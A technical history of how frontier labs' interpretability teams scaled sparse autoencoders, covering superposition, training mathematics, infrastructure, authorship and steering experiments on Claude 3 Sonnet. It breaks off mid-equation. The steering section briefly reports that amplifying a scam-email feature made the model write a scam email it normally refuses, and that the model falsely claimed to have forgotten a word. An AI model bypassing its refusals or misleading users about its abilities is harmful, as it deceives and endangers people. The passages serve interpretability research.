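# Engineering-heavy interpretability teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the scaling of dictionary learning

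## Sparse autoencoders, and why scaling them became an engineering problem

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a neural network's internals, which computations produce its behaviour. A large language model learns its computations during training, so its developers can read every number inside it and still not know what most of them mean. From 2023, the interpretability teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put much of their effort into dictionary learning, which splits a model's internal activity into a large set of parts that people can often interpret. One researcher can do this alone on a small model, but a commercial model takes many chips, enormous datasets and purpose-built software, so the labs hired and organized accordingly.

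### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, called the residual stream, as a channel that all the layers communicate through and that does no processing itself. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one token at a time. They multiply the vector by a matrix to get values for a larger set of units, called neurons, apply a simple nonlinear function to each value, and multiply by a second matrix to return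 to the original size. The numbers at any of these points are the model's activations. A large model's residual stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions, and each MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons.

The models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues analyzed had at most two layers and no MLP layers, partly because MLP layers had proved much harder to understand. Neurons are the obvious units to study in an MLP layer, but most of them don't represent a single concept. In a small language model that Anthropic studied later, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

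One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Because the directions overlap, when one concept is present, others look faintly present too. But if most concepts are absent from most text, they rarely interfere with each other.

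In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that tiny networks do store more concepts than they have dimensions. They trained a network to store five concepts of differing importance in two dimensions and then recover all five. When every concept was present all the time, the network stored the two most important, one per dimension, and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the two concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A purely linear network never stored more concepts than dimensions, however often the concepts were absent. Storing the extra concepts depends on a nonlinear step, here the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero and so filters out small interference. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear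 how much of this carries over to real networks.

Anthropic spent a good while trying to train models without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes models in which only one neuron was active at a time, which rules superposition out, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The paper's explanation can be illustrated with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because training reduces loss, it favors the polysemantic neuron. Anthropic gave up on changing the architecture and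 turned to decomposing activations after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Dictionary learning describes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Finding the best few directions exactly is NP-hard, so classical methods approximate them by searching step by step. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these methods but chose a cruder one, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Sharkey and colleagues had already tried on a one-layer transformer. They chose it partly because it works on very large datasets. They also worried that a more powerful method might find structure that the model itself can't use, whereas an SAE is roughly as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

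An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer list of feature activations:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The decoder rebuilds the vector from them, where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$ and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

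Training then minimizes, averaged over a great many activations,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, puts a charge on feature activation, and $\lambda$ sets the rate. (The directions have length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty for free, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.)

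Given the three-dimensional activation (1.2, 1.6, 1.1), the linear step of an SAE encoder with six features might give the scores −0.4, −0.2, 1.0, 2.0, −0.1 and −0.6. The ReLU zeroes the negative scores, which leaves feature 3 at 1.0 and feature 4 at 2.0. If feature 3 points along (0, 0, 1), feature 4 points along (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the decoder's constant is zero, the decoder returns (1.2, 1.6, 1.0). The third coordinate is off by 0.1, so the squared error is 0.01. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.6, and the loss is 0.61.

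Now suppose features 1 and 2 point along the first two axes. Features 1, 2 and 3 could rebuild the vector perfectly, at activations of 1.2, 1.6 and 1.1, but the loss would be 0.78. So training favours the two-feature description even though it is less exact. Training also favours leaving the small error in that description, because raising feature 3 to 1.1 would make the reconstruction perfect but increase the loss to 0.62. For this reason, SAEs with an L1 penalty systematically understate how strongly their features are present, a flaw researchers call shrinkage.

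L0 is the average number of features active on a token (in the example, 2). A lower L0 makes the result easier to read but loses more information. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports this tradeoff for an SAE with 131,072 features on a one-layer model. Raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut L0 from about 100 to 20, but replacing the layer's real activations with reconstructed ones then preserved only 91% of the layer's contribution to next-token prediction, down from 98%. The mathematics doesn't determine which L0 is best. Bricken and colleagues had recommended 10 to 20 for a one-layer model, while Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) defends about 60 for GPT-2 XL because it is a far more complex model. OpenAI's TopK rule and Google DeepMind's JumpReLU later replaced the L1 penalty with other ways of keeping L0 low.

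A dead feature is one that does not activate over a large sample of text. It takes up memory and computation but contributes nothing. Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead features by resampling them. At four points in training, they reset each feature that had not activated for 12,500 steps towards an activation that the SAE was reconstructing poorly.

### What Anthropic showed in October 2023

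In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that has an MLP layer. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of its MLP activations and examined one with 4,096 features in detail. Of those features, 168 were dead, and another 292 activated on less than one token in a million.

Many of the other features made sense. One activates on Arabic script, which accounts for only 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens where the feature is active, and 98% of those where it is strongly active. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Someone looking at neurons would have missed it, since the neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

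That feature was hand-picked. For a fairer test, co-author Adam Jermyn scored randomly chosen features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale that runs to 14. He scored only 162 features and neurons because the scoring is slow. Anthropic's model Claude also wrote an explanation of each feature and used it to predict which next tokens the feature promotes. Its predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%. A second automated score, which tests how well Claude's explanation predicts where a feature activates, is less trustworthy, because features from a control transformer with shuffled weights got a higher median than the real ones. Many of the control's features fire on a single token, which makes them trivial to explain.

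Two other findings gave researchers reasons to train bigger dictionaries. The first was that the 4,096 features preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction, while a dictionary of 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues expected the remainder to depend on a long tail of rare features, so each further gain would need more features than the last. The second was that features split as dictionaries grew, so there may be no correct number of features. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three: one mainly for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction nobody had been looking for.

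Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, trained his own SAE on an open-source one-layer model and replicated the core results, although more than half of his features fell into a cluster that almost never activated and that he couldn't interpret. Cunningham and colleagues had meanwhile got similar results on somewhat larger models. All of these models were far smaller than commercial systems. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which took the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) treated it as an open question whether practical engineering problems, or something more fundamental about how large models operate, would stop the method from working on them.

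### Why size changed the work

Bricken and colleagues had already made a rough estimate of the engineering involved. For one MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, a dictionary 100 times as wide would have a million features. Each feature needs 10,000 encoder weights and 10,000 decoder weights, so the dictionary would have about 20 billion parameters, compared with about 4 million in the SAE they had studied closely. Rare concepts also need a lot of text before they appear often enough to learn, so training the dictionary might require a good part of the model's own training data, and could conceivably cost more than training the model had. They were encouraged that much of the field's agenda would now depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", because frontier labs are good at solving such problems.

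The computation needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so doubling both quadruples it. Large SAEs therefore take too much computation for anyone to find good settings by trying them at full size. Anthropic instead used scaling laws, a method from language model training. It fitted curves to the results of many small runs, then extrapolated to decide how to divide a large computing budget between more features and longer training. At larger sizes, the 2023 training method also often produced many dead or nearly identical features, so the team had to change the penalty, the initialization and the learning-rate schedule.

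Training an SAE also takes a lot of data. It trains on activations, which exist only while the model is running, so engineers have to run the model over billions of tokens and record them. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes one such job at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire wanted activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. At a naive 100 tokens per second, that would take about a year. Goodfire instead modified a high-speed inference server, software that runs a model for many users at once, and with ten machines of eight GPUs each could finish in six hours. The server is fast because it merges unrelated texts into one batch and cuts long texts into chunks, so the engineers also had to write code to match each activation to its token. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes.

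A single careless line of code can make this kind of job fail. Scaling SAEs to larger models was one of the Google DeepMind team's two main goals in April 2024. Researchers there found that requesting one layer's activations could make the compiled program hold every layer's activations at once, enough to exhaust the chip's memory.

Activations also need shuffling so that every batch is varied, because neighbouring tokens come from the same document and resemble each other. This is easy with a small dataset. Strad, a blogger who summarized a discussion among Anthropic's interpretability researchers, reports that the team was eventually shuffling petabytes, which slowed experiments so much that they stopped to design a new method. According to the same summary, SAEs that had once fitted on a single GPU now had to run across several, so the team had to decide how to divide the parameters among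 them. Twenty billion parameters at four bytes each fill 80 gigabytes, about all the memory of a top GPU in 2023, and training also stores extra numbers for each parameter.

After training, someone has to look at the features. At a minute each, a million features would take one person about eight working years. *Towards Monosemanticity* came with an interactive page for every feature in 90 dictionaries, showing example texts and effects on the output, and with labels generated by Claude. Checking labels can also be expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimated that using a large model to simulate 100,000 features on one passage of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at the prices of the time. Anthropic's 2025 cross-layer transcoders, which connect features across a model's layers, added more of the same kinds of work.

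Training SAEs at this scale looks a lot like pretraining, the long first phase in which a lab trains a language model on huge amounts of text. Both involve one pass over an enormous shuffled dataset, parameters spread over many chips, and a few large runs planned from many small ones. It looks much less like the interpretability of 2022, when anyone could reproduce several of the toy-model figures in a notebook that Elhage and colleagues had put online. But in pretraining, a lower loss fairly reliably means a better model, whereas an SAE's loss is a proxy for what researchers want, which is readable features that reflect what the model computes. A team can therefore get very good at lowering the loss without learning whether it is the right measure. Anthropic warned that the link between the two is imperfect and might break at sufficient scale.

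Work on *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) was already divided among its 24 authors. Tom Henighan led the project, Shan Carter managed the team and Chris Olah gave general research guidance, while others were credited with infrastructure, data tooling or the visual interface. Research and engineering still overlapped, because Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton worked out the training algorithm and also built much of the infrastructure that ran it. By April 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team had 17 people, in a field that it estimated at perhaps 50 full-time positions. What did organizing around this kind of engineering make possible, and what did it leave unexplored when so much of a small field was working on one method?

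## Anthropic, 2023 to 2024: extracting features from Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, eight months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's interpretability team published dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model. Many of the team's members were new, as Anthropic had hired 10 people for it during 2023. The team had 17 members in April and 18 when the paper came out, and Templeton and colleagues used the paper to advertise for managers, scientists and engineers.

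The team's main groups worked on dictionary learning, attention and circuits. In April, Anthropic also announced a smaller working group on more interpretable model architectures. One obstacle to interpretability was layer normalization, a step that rescales a transformer's activations and makes it much harder to trace how one part of the model influences another. The team had spent years trying to get rid of it. The working group's members belonged to both Interpretability and Pretraining, the team that trains Anthropic's models, so they could help put their ideas into a real model. Alongside this work, scaling dictionary learning had been a major priority since October 2023.

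### Research leads and managers

Anthropic separates choosing a scientific direction from managing people. According to Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, a job advertisement from 2025 or later, each manager is paired with a research lead who manages nobody. The two work together on direction, planning and hiring. The manager also turns research ideas into concrete goals, oversees the work, and looks after careers and performance. In a similar advertisement from late 2024, Anthropic named Chris Olah as the research lead and invited applicants to become "one of the managers", so the team had more than one manager by then.

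In the later advertisement, Anthropic also gives a reason to organize this way. It believes that "the highest-impact AI research will be big science", and works as one team on a few large efforts rather than many small puzzles. A large shared effort needs people to build tools for everyone else and someone to keep track of who is doing what.

On the Sonnet paper, as on *Towards Monosemanticity*, Olah gave high-level research guidance, Shan Carter managed the team and Tom Henighan led the project. Templeton and colleagues name a lead for each part of the paper: Tom Conerly for the scaling work, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson for two parts each, and Henighan for the safety-relevant features.

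"A few leads directing many engineers" describes the formal roles fairly well but the daily work less well, because the leads did a lot more than direct. Henighan wrote the first prototype of the software that ran the team's jobs, and helped with the scaling experiments. Olah wrote the introduction, discussion and related work, and identified a family of geography features. Carter worked on many of the diagrams.

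### Who built the tools

Separate jobs record activations, shuffle them, train the SAE and prepare its features for people to look at, and most of these jobs need the output of an earlier one. Conerly, Adly Templeton and Henighan designed an orchestrator, a program that automatically runs chains of jobs like these on a cluster of machines. Henighan wrote a prototype, and Jonathan Marcus then built the version the project used. Marcus and Brian Chen added a web interface for monitoring the jobs.

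Templeton implemented tensor parallelism, which splits a network's weight matrices across several chips. An SAE with 34 million features needs something like this. Anthropic has not published the size of Sonnet's residual stream, but even if it had only 4,096 dimensions, typical of a small open model at the time, the SAE would have 2 × 4,096 × 33,554,432 weights, or about 275 billion. At four bytes each, they would take up 1.1 terabytes, which is the combined memory of about 14 top GPUs.

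An SAE splits naturally by feature. If each chip $k$ holds the encoder and decoder weights for its own set of features $S_k$, then every chip can take the same activation vector and work out its own features' part of the reconstruction. Adding the parts gives the usual result:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_k \Big( \sum_{i \in S_k} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big)$$

To reconstruct the activation, the chips only have to exchange the inner sums, which are vectors of the same length as the activation, instead of their millions of feature activations.

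Other contributions were closer to ordinary software maintenance. Conerly argued for regularly training a standard set of baseline SAEs, so that researchers could compare each experiment with a known result and notice if a code change had made training worse. Conerly and Marcus built and ran the system. Templeton and Conerly were mainly responsible for dealing with failed tests, and nine other people joined a code clean-up that Templeton organized.

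The team also built tools for examining the features. Templeton, Marcus and Conerly extended the feature visualizations to millions of features, while Chen and Adam Pearce built the interface. Marcus and Henighan wrote a basic inference server that runs the SAE on request, which several other tools relied on. Andy Jones made it possible to record activations and put altered ones back into the model. Jack Lindsey, with help from Marcus, created an interface for steering, which means changing a feature's activation to see how the model's output changes. Conerly then made that interface faster, so the team could develop it more quickly.

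### Were the engineers and scientists separate groups?

The research scientist and research engineer jobs overlap in Anthropic's advertisements. In both *Research Scientist, Interpretability* and *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, Anthropic asks for someone to develop methods for understanding language models by reverse engineering the algorithms in their weights. The copy of the scientist advertisement on the job site Teal also includes building infrastructure for experiments. In a hiring thread, Anthropic said that most of the team had come from other fields, including physics, neuroscience, data visualization and software engineering.

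The sample projects for engineers were more specialized, though. They included a pipeline to collect and shuffle petabytes of activations, and Garcon, a tool for accessing a model's internals from a notebook. By September 2024, Anthropic was advertising a separate job for machine learning infrastructure engineers, with nearly the same sample projects.

The Sonnet paper's contribution statement is better evidence than the advertisements because it records what people did. The table below sorts the paper's 26 authors by the work credited to them in that statement. Infrastructure covers building or maintaining software and working out how to train the SAEs. Analysis covers finding, testing or interpreting features. Helping with either kind of work counts, but writing, diagrams, management and general guidance do not.

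| Work | Number | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure only | 5 | Conerly, Henighan, Jones, Marcus, Rees |
| Both | 10 | Ameisen, Bricken, Chen, Citro, Cunningham, Lindsey, McDougall, Pearce, Templeton, Turner |
| Analysis only | 10 | Batson, Durmus, Freeman, Hume, Jermyn, MacDiarmid, Mosconi, Olah, Sumers, Tamkin |
| Neither | 1 | Carter |

Two thirds of the 15 people who worked on infrastructure also worked on the analysis. Trenton Bricken, for instance, came up with one of the bigger improvements to SAE training, added support for images, and ran the automated tests of how interpretable the features were. Lindsey ran scaling experiments, built the steering interface, led the steering experiments, and wrote or co-wrote five parts of the paper.

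The number of authors who worked on both infrastructure and feature analysis depends on whether minor help counts. Templeton's only analysis credit is for supporting someone else's experiment, and Nick Turner and Callum McDougall's only infrastructure credit is for the code clean-up. Without such minor help, seven people did both. The three first-listed authors, Templeton, Conerly and Marcus, built much of the infrastructure and did almost no feature analysis. Ten authors analyzed features without building any of the tools. Some of those ten probably worked elsewhere at Anthropic, since the team had 18 people and the paper has 26 authors.

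The claim that engineers and scientists were not separate groups is therefore about half right. The two groups overlapped heavily, but some people specialized in engineering and others in science. The infrastructure specialists did not rank lower, since Templeton and Conerly share first place in the author list. These two also did experimental work. With Bricken and Marcus, they ran most of the many experiments needed to improve the SAEs.

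### Shuffling the activations

Marcus, with help from Conerly, wrote the code that shuffled the activations before training. At 4,096 dimensions and two bytes per number, each token's activation vector takes up about 8 kilobytes, so 12 billion tokens fill 100 terabytes.

Suppose there are 100 terabytes of activations to shuffle, and 100 machines that can each hold a little over one terabyte in memory. In one simple method, each machine reads the whole dataset, keeps its own random 1%, shuffles that in memory and writes it out. This works, but the machines read 10,000 terabytes in total. With ten times as much data and ten times as many machines, they would read a hundred times as much.

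The standard solution takes two passes:

1. Each machine reads a different 1% of the original data. It sends every activation vector to one of 100 piles, chosen at random, and writes the piles to storage.
2. Each machine loads one complete pile, which now contains vectors from all over the dataset. It shuffles the pile in memory and writes it out.

Joining the shuffled piles end to end gives a properly random order, because every vector was equally likely to land in any pile and in any position within it. The machines read 200 terabytes instead of 10,000, and the amount of reading grows only in proportion to the amount of data. The piles vary slightly in size, so each machine needs a little spare memory.

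After the first pass, neighbouring tokens from one document would usually be in different piles, but each pile would still follow the original order of the documents. Without the second pass, which removes that order, training would see the beginning of the dataset first and the end last.

### Scaling laws and the one per cent rule

In April 2024, Anthropic described scaling laws for SAEs trained on a four-layer transformer, then repeated the analysis on Sonnet. Lindsey, Conerly and Henighan ran the experiments.

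If $F$ is the number of features and $T$ the number of training steps, the computation $C$ needed is proportional to $F \times T$. The team trained SAEs with many combinations of the two while holding other settings fixed. For each computing budget, it noted which combination reached the lowest loss. Templeton and colleagues found that these best results approximately followed power laws:

$$L_{\text{best}} \propto C^{-\alpha}, \qquad F_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\,p}, \qquad T_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\,q}$$

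Since $F \times T$ must grow in proportion to $C$, $p$ and $q$ must add up to 1. On Sonnet, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so $p$ was a little over one half. If $p$ were 0.55, multiplying the compute budget by ten would multiply the best number of features by about 3.5 and the best number of steps by about 2.8. The best learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, fell as the budget grew. The team extrapolated that trend too, then tried a narrow range of rates for the final runs. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that the balance between features and steps might shift at budgets larger than those they tested.

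The team tested each proposed change to the training method across a range of dictionary sizes, sparsity penalty strengths and transformer sizes, on both MLP layers and the residual stream. Anthropic says the team was generally excited by a change that consistently cut the loss by at least 1%, or that left the loss about the same and made the method simpler.

Anthropic considered one change the most important. The 2023 method fixed every feature's direction at length one, so that training could not dodge the sparsity penalty. The new penalty instead multiplies each activation by the length of its direction:

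$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

Halving an activation and doubling the length of its direction now leaves the penalty unchanged, so the lengths can vary freely. Bricken proposed the idea and first tried it in a related setting. Conerly and Templeton then confirmed that it helped here.

A threshold like 1% lets many small improvements add up, and a team can apply it without long debate over each change. It also focuses everyone's effort on one number. Anthropic acknowledged that this work "was explicitly focused on lowering loss" and had not dealt with the fact that loss was not the real goal. Even the standard measurements did not always change together. Training for twice as long with half as many features sometimes changed the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty by less than 1%, yet cut L0 by 30%.

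### Three dictionaries, and what size bought

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so training on it takes less compute. They also believed that large models often spread a concept over several layers, a problem they called cross-layer superposition. Using the residual stream partly avoids this problem because it adds up the outputs of all the earlier layers.

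They trained three dictionaries. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The dictionaries differed greatly in how many features were dead, meaning inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

| Features | Dead | Live features |
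|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features. On average, doubling the dictionary raised the number of live features by a little over 60%. Going from 1 million to 4 million features yielded 54 more live features for every 100 features added, while going from 4 million to 34 million yielded only 31. Nearly 22 million features in the largest dictionary were dead.

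The dead features seem to reflect a fault in the training method rather than a shortage of concepts, since the largest dictionary still missed many. In April, Anthropic had reported that its new method left under 1% of features dead, by the same 10-million-sample test, and that it had trained dictionaries of several million features without problems. It had therefore stopped using resampling, a technique that revives dead features. The method evidently did not work as well on Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training could reduce the number of dead features.

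Larger dictionaries divided concepts more finely and also added new ones. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. The team had already seen this pattern, called feature splitting, in its one-layer model. The two larger dictionaries also had features for earthquakes with no counterpart among the nearest features in the smallest.

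Hoagy Cunningham tested how complete the dictionaries were. Sonnet can list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary was more likely than not to have the feature once the concept's frequency reached roughly one divided by the number of live features. With about 12 million live features, the threshold was about once in 12 million tokens, or slightly less often.

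By this rule, a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features, some 85 times as many as the team's largest. Templeton and colleagues pointed out that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Computation then grows with the square of the number of features. On that rough assumption, and if the share of dead features stayed the same, the dictionary with a billion live features would take about 7,000 times as much computation as the 34-million-feature one.

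A reconstruction may still capture a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State would together identify New York City.

### What the features responded to

Templeton and colleagues compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons. Claude 3 Opus scored their interpretability using the 2023 method of predicting activations from an explanation, and the features scored significantly higher on average. Most of the features tested also did not simply duplicate a neuron, since 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

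Some features were abstract. One activated on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. It also activated on division by zero and other errors. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues chose these examples, and they had trouble measuring whether a feature activates every time its concept appears.

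The features could also show intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. Batson and Emmanuel Ameisen gave Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To complete it, the model has to get from Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers to California to Sacramento. Features for these steps were active but hard to spot by strength alone, because the Lakers feature ranked 70th and the California feature 97th.

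To find them, the team used attribution, an estimate of how much each feature pushed the model towards "Sacramento" and away from "Albany":

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in the activation vector on the difference between the two cities' scores. The formula multiplies a feature's strength by the effect of its direction. Attribution takes much less computation than ablation, which switches off each feature and runs the model again. In the two examples the team checked, attribution had a correlation of about 0.8 with the effect of ablation, compared with 0.12 for activation strength alone.

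Templeton and colleagues called the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked. On other prompts, the most important features often represented only the input or the output, perhaps because the interesting computation happened in a layer without an SAE.

### Steering

Seeing a feature activate on text about bridges does not show that the model uses it. For that, the team steered the model. It split each activation vector into the part the SAE could reconstruct and the error left over, set one feature to a chosen value $c$, and put the two parts back together. Everything else cancels, so the new vector is

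$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Steering adds a multiple of one feature's direction to the vector and leaves the rest unchanged, including the part the SAE did not reconstruct. The team did this at every token, then ran the later layers as usual.

Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value made Sonnet identify itself as the bridge. Turning up the code error feature produced an error message for correct code. Turning it down made the model predict the output that buggy code would have given without the bug. Anthropic wrote in its public summary that turning a scam email feature up far enough made the model write a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. Anthropic also let the public try the bridge version, "Golden Gate Claude". According to the company's *Interpretability info sheet*, it was available for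 24 hours and brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything.

In an experiment closer to a safety use, a user asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its context. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. Setting that feature to twice its maximum value made the model reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget it. Using a feature for openness and honesty instead had a similar effect.

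These results are good evidence that the directions affect what the model does, but weaker evidence about what the features do in normal use, since the team usually had to set them beyond any value seen in the training data. At around a hundred times the maximum seen value, the output typically became nonsense. Lindsey had tried milder changes on a four-layer model, switching features off or doubling them. Anthropic reported that this affected the model's predictions significantly more than chance would suggest, but called the experiment preliminary.

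The team also did not show that steering required a dictionary. Lindsey compared features with a much simpler method, which subtracts the average activation on text without a concept from the average on text with it, then adds the resulting direction to the model's activations. Features worked better in five of seven examples, and the two methods were about equal in the other two. But the team had picked examples where steering with a feature already worked, and the simpler method used only one or two texts of each kind. Templeton and colleagues accepted that the simpler method might do as well or better with more texts. They thought the main advantage of a dictionary was that it could find concepts nobody had thought to look for.

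They also said plainly that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) praised the experiments but wanted Anthropic to show that its methods could compete on practical tasks.

### A measure nobody fully trusted

Templeton and colleagues listed "inability to evaluate" among the limitations of their work. The loss was only a proxy for what they wanted, and they had no principled way to balance its two parts, accurate reconstruction and sparsity. The scaling laws predicted only the loss, so the same doubt applied to them.

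The team had already run into this problem. To reduce shrinkage, it tried a sparsity penalty based on the tanh function. The standard measurements improved, but the features became harder to interpret, and nobody knew why. Judged by the 1% rule alone, the change might have looked like progress. Anthropic still relied on people looking at features, and in August 2024 it published work on ways to evaluate the interpretability of dictionary features directly.

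The other large limitation was computation. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet, even in the one layer they studied, though they had no way to estimate the total. Finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computation than training Sonnet itself, which they considered untenable. They suggested reducing the computation SAEs need or getting them to learn rare features from less data. Hardware limits later eased for small models. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire worked with models of two to three billion parameters and fitted an SAE with 1,048,576 features, as many as Anthropic's smallest, on a single GPU.

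One view in *Quick thoughts on scaling monosemanticity*, an online discussion of the paper, was that Anthropic had mostly applied existing techniques to a larger model, that this had worked well, and that the old challenges all remained. That is fair but undersells the result, because before May 2024 it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model at all. Afterwards, the open questions were whether the features were the right ones and how they fitted together. SAEs on a single layer could not answer the second question. Templeton and colleagues wanted to use transcoders, which approximate what an MLP layer computes, but did not yet know how to handle concepts spread over several layers.

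## Anthropic, 2025: tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published two papers on how features work together, which the team's single-layer dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet could not show. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described a way to diagram the steps between a prompt and the model's next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

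### The next five hurdles

Chris Olah, the team's research lead, had written down what he saw as the main remaining problems eight months earlier. His note "The Next Five Hurdles" appeared in Anthropic's updates for July 2024. A year before, he wrote, he would have named superposition as the most important open problem. Dictionary learning had since made a lot of progress on it, and he now listed five others:

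- Missing features: dictionaries find only some of the concepts a model has learned.
- Cross-layer superposition: a model can spread one concept or one step of computation over several layers.
- Attention superposition: a model can likewise spread one behaviour over several attention heads, the units that move information between tokens.
- Interference weights: because features overlap, a model's weights connect many pairs of features that have nothing to do with each other.
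- Zooming out: a complete list of features and connections would still be far too long for anyone to understand piece by piece.

In a companion note, Olah illustrated the problem of missing features. The largest Sonnet dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the team had found.

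Over the following months the team concentrated on cross-layer superposition. In October 2024, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues) introduced dictionaries whose features can span several layers, and the 2025 papers use one kind of crosscoder. The team also trained larger dictionaries and made partial attempts at interference weights and zooming out, but left attention for later.

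Olah's list matches the work that followed, which is fairly good evidence that he influenced its direction, but he didn't set it alone. The Sonnet paper had already described cross-layer superposition as an obstacle. Three of the four core contributors to the crosscoder note, Adly Templeton, Jonathan Marcus and Tom Conerly, had built much of the 2024 infrastructure.

### The cross-layer transcoder

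An SAE reconstructs its input activations, which makes it awkward for tracing computation. A nonlinear MLP layer lies between SAE features in one layer and those in the next, so the effect of one feature on another depends on everything else that is active. A transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and predicts its output. Its features replace the layer's neurons and can affect features in later layers simply by adding to the residual stream.

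In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations there are

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big)$$

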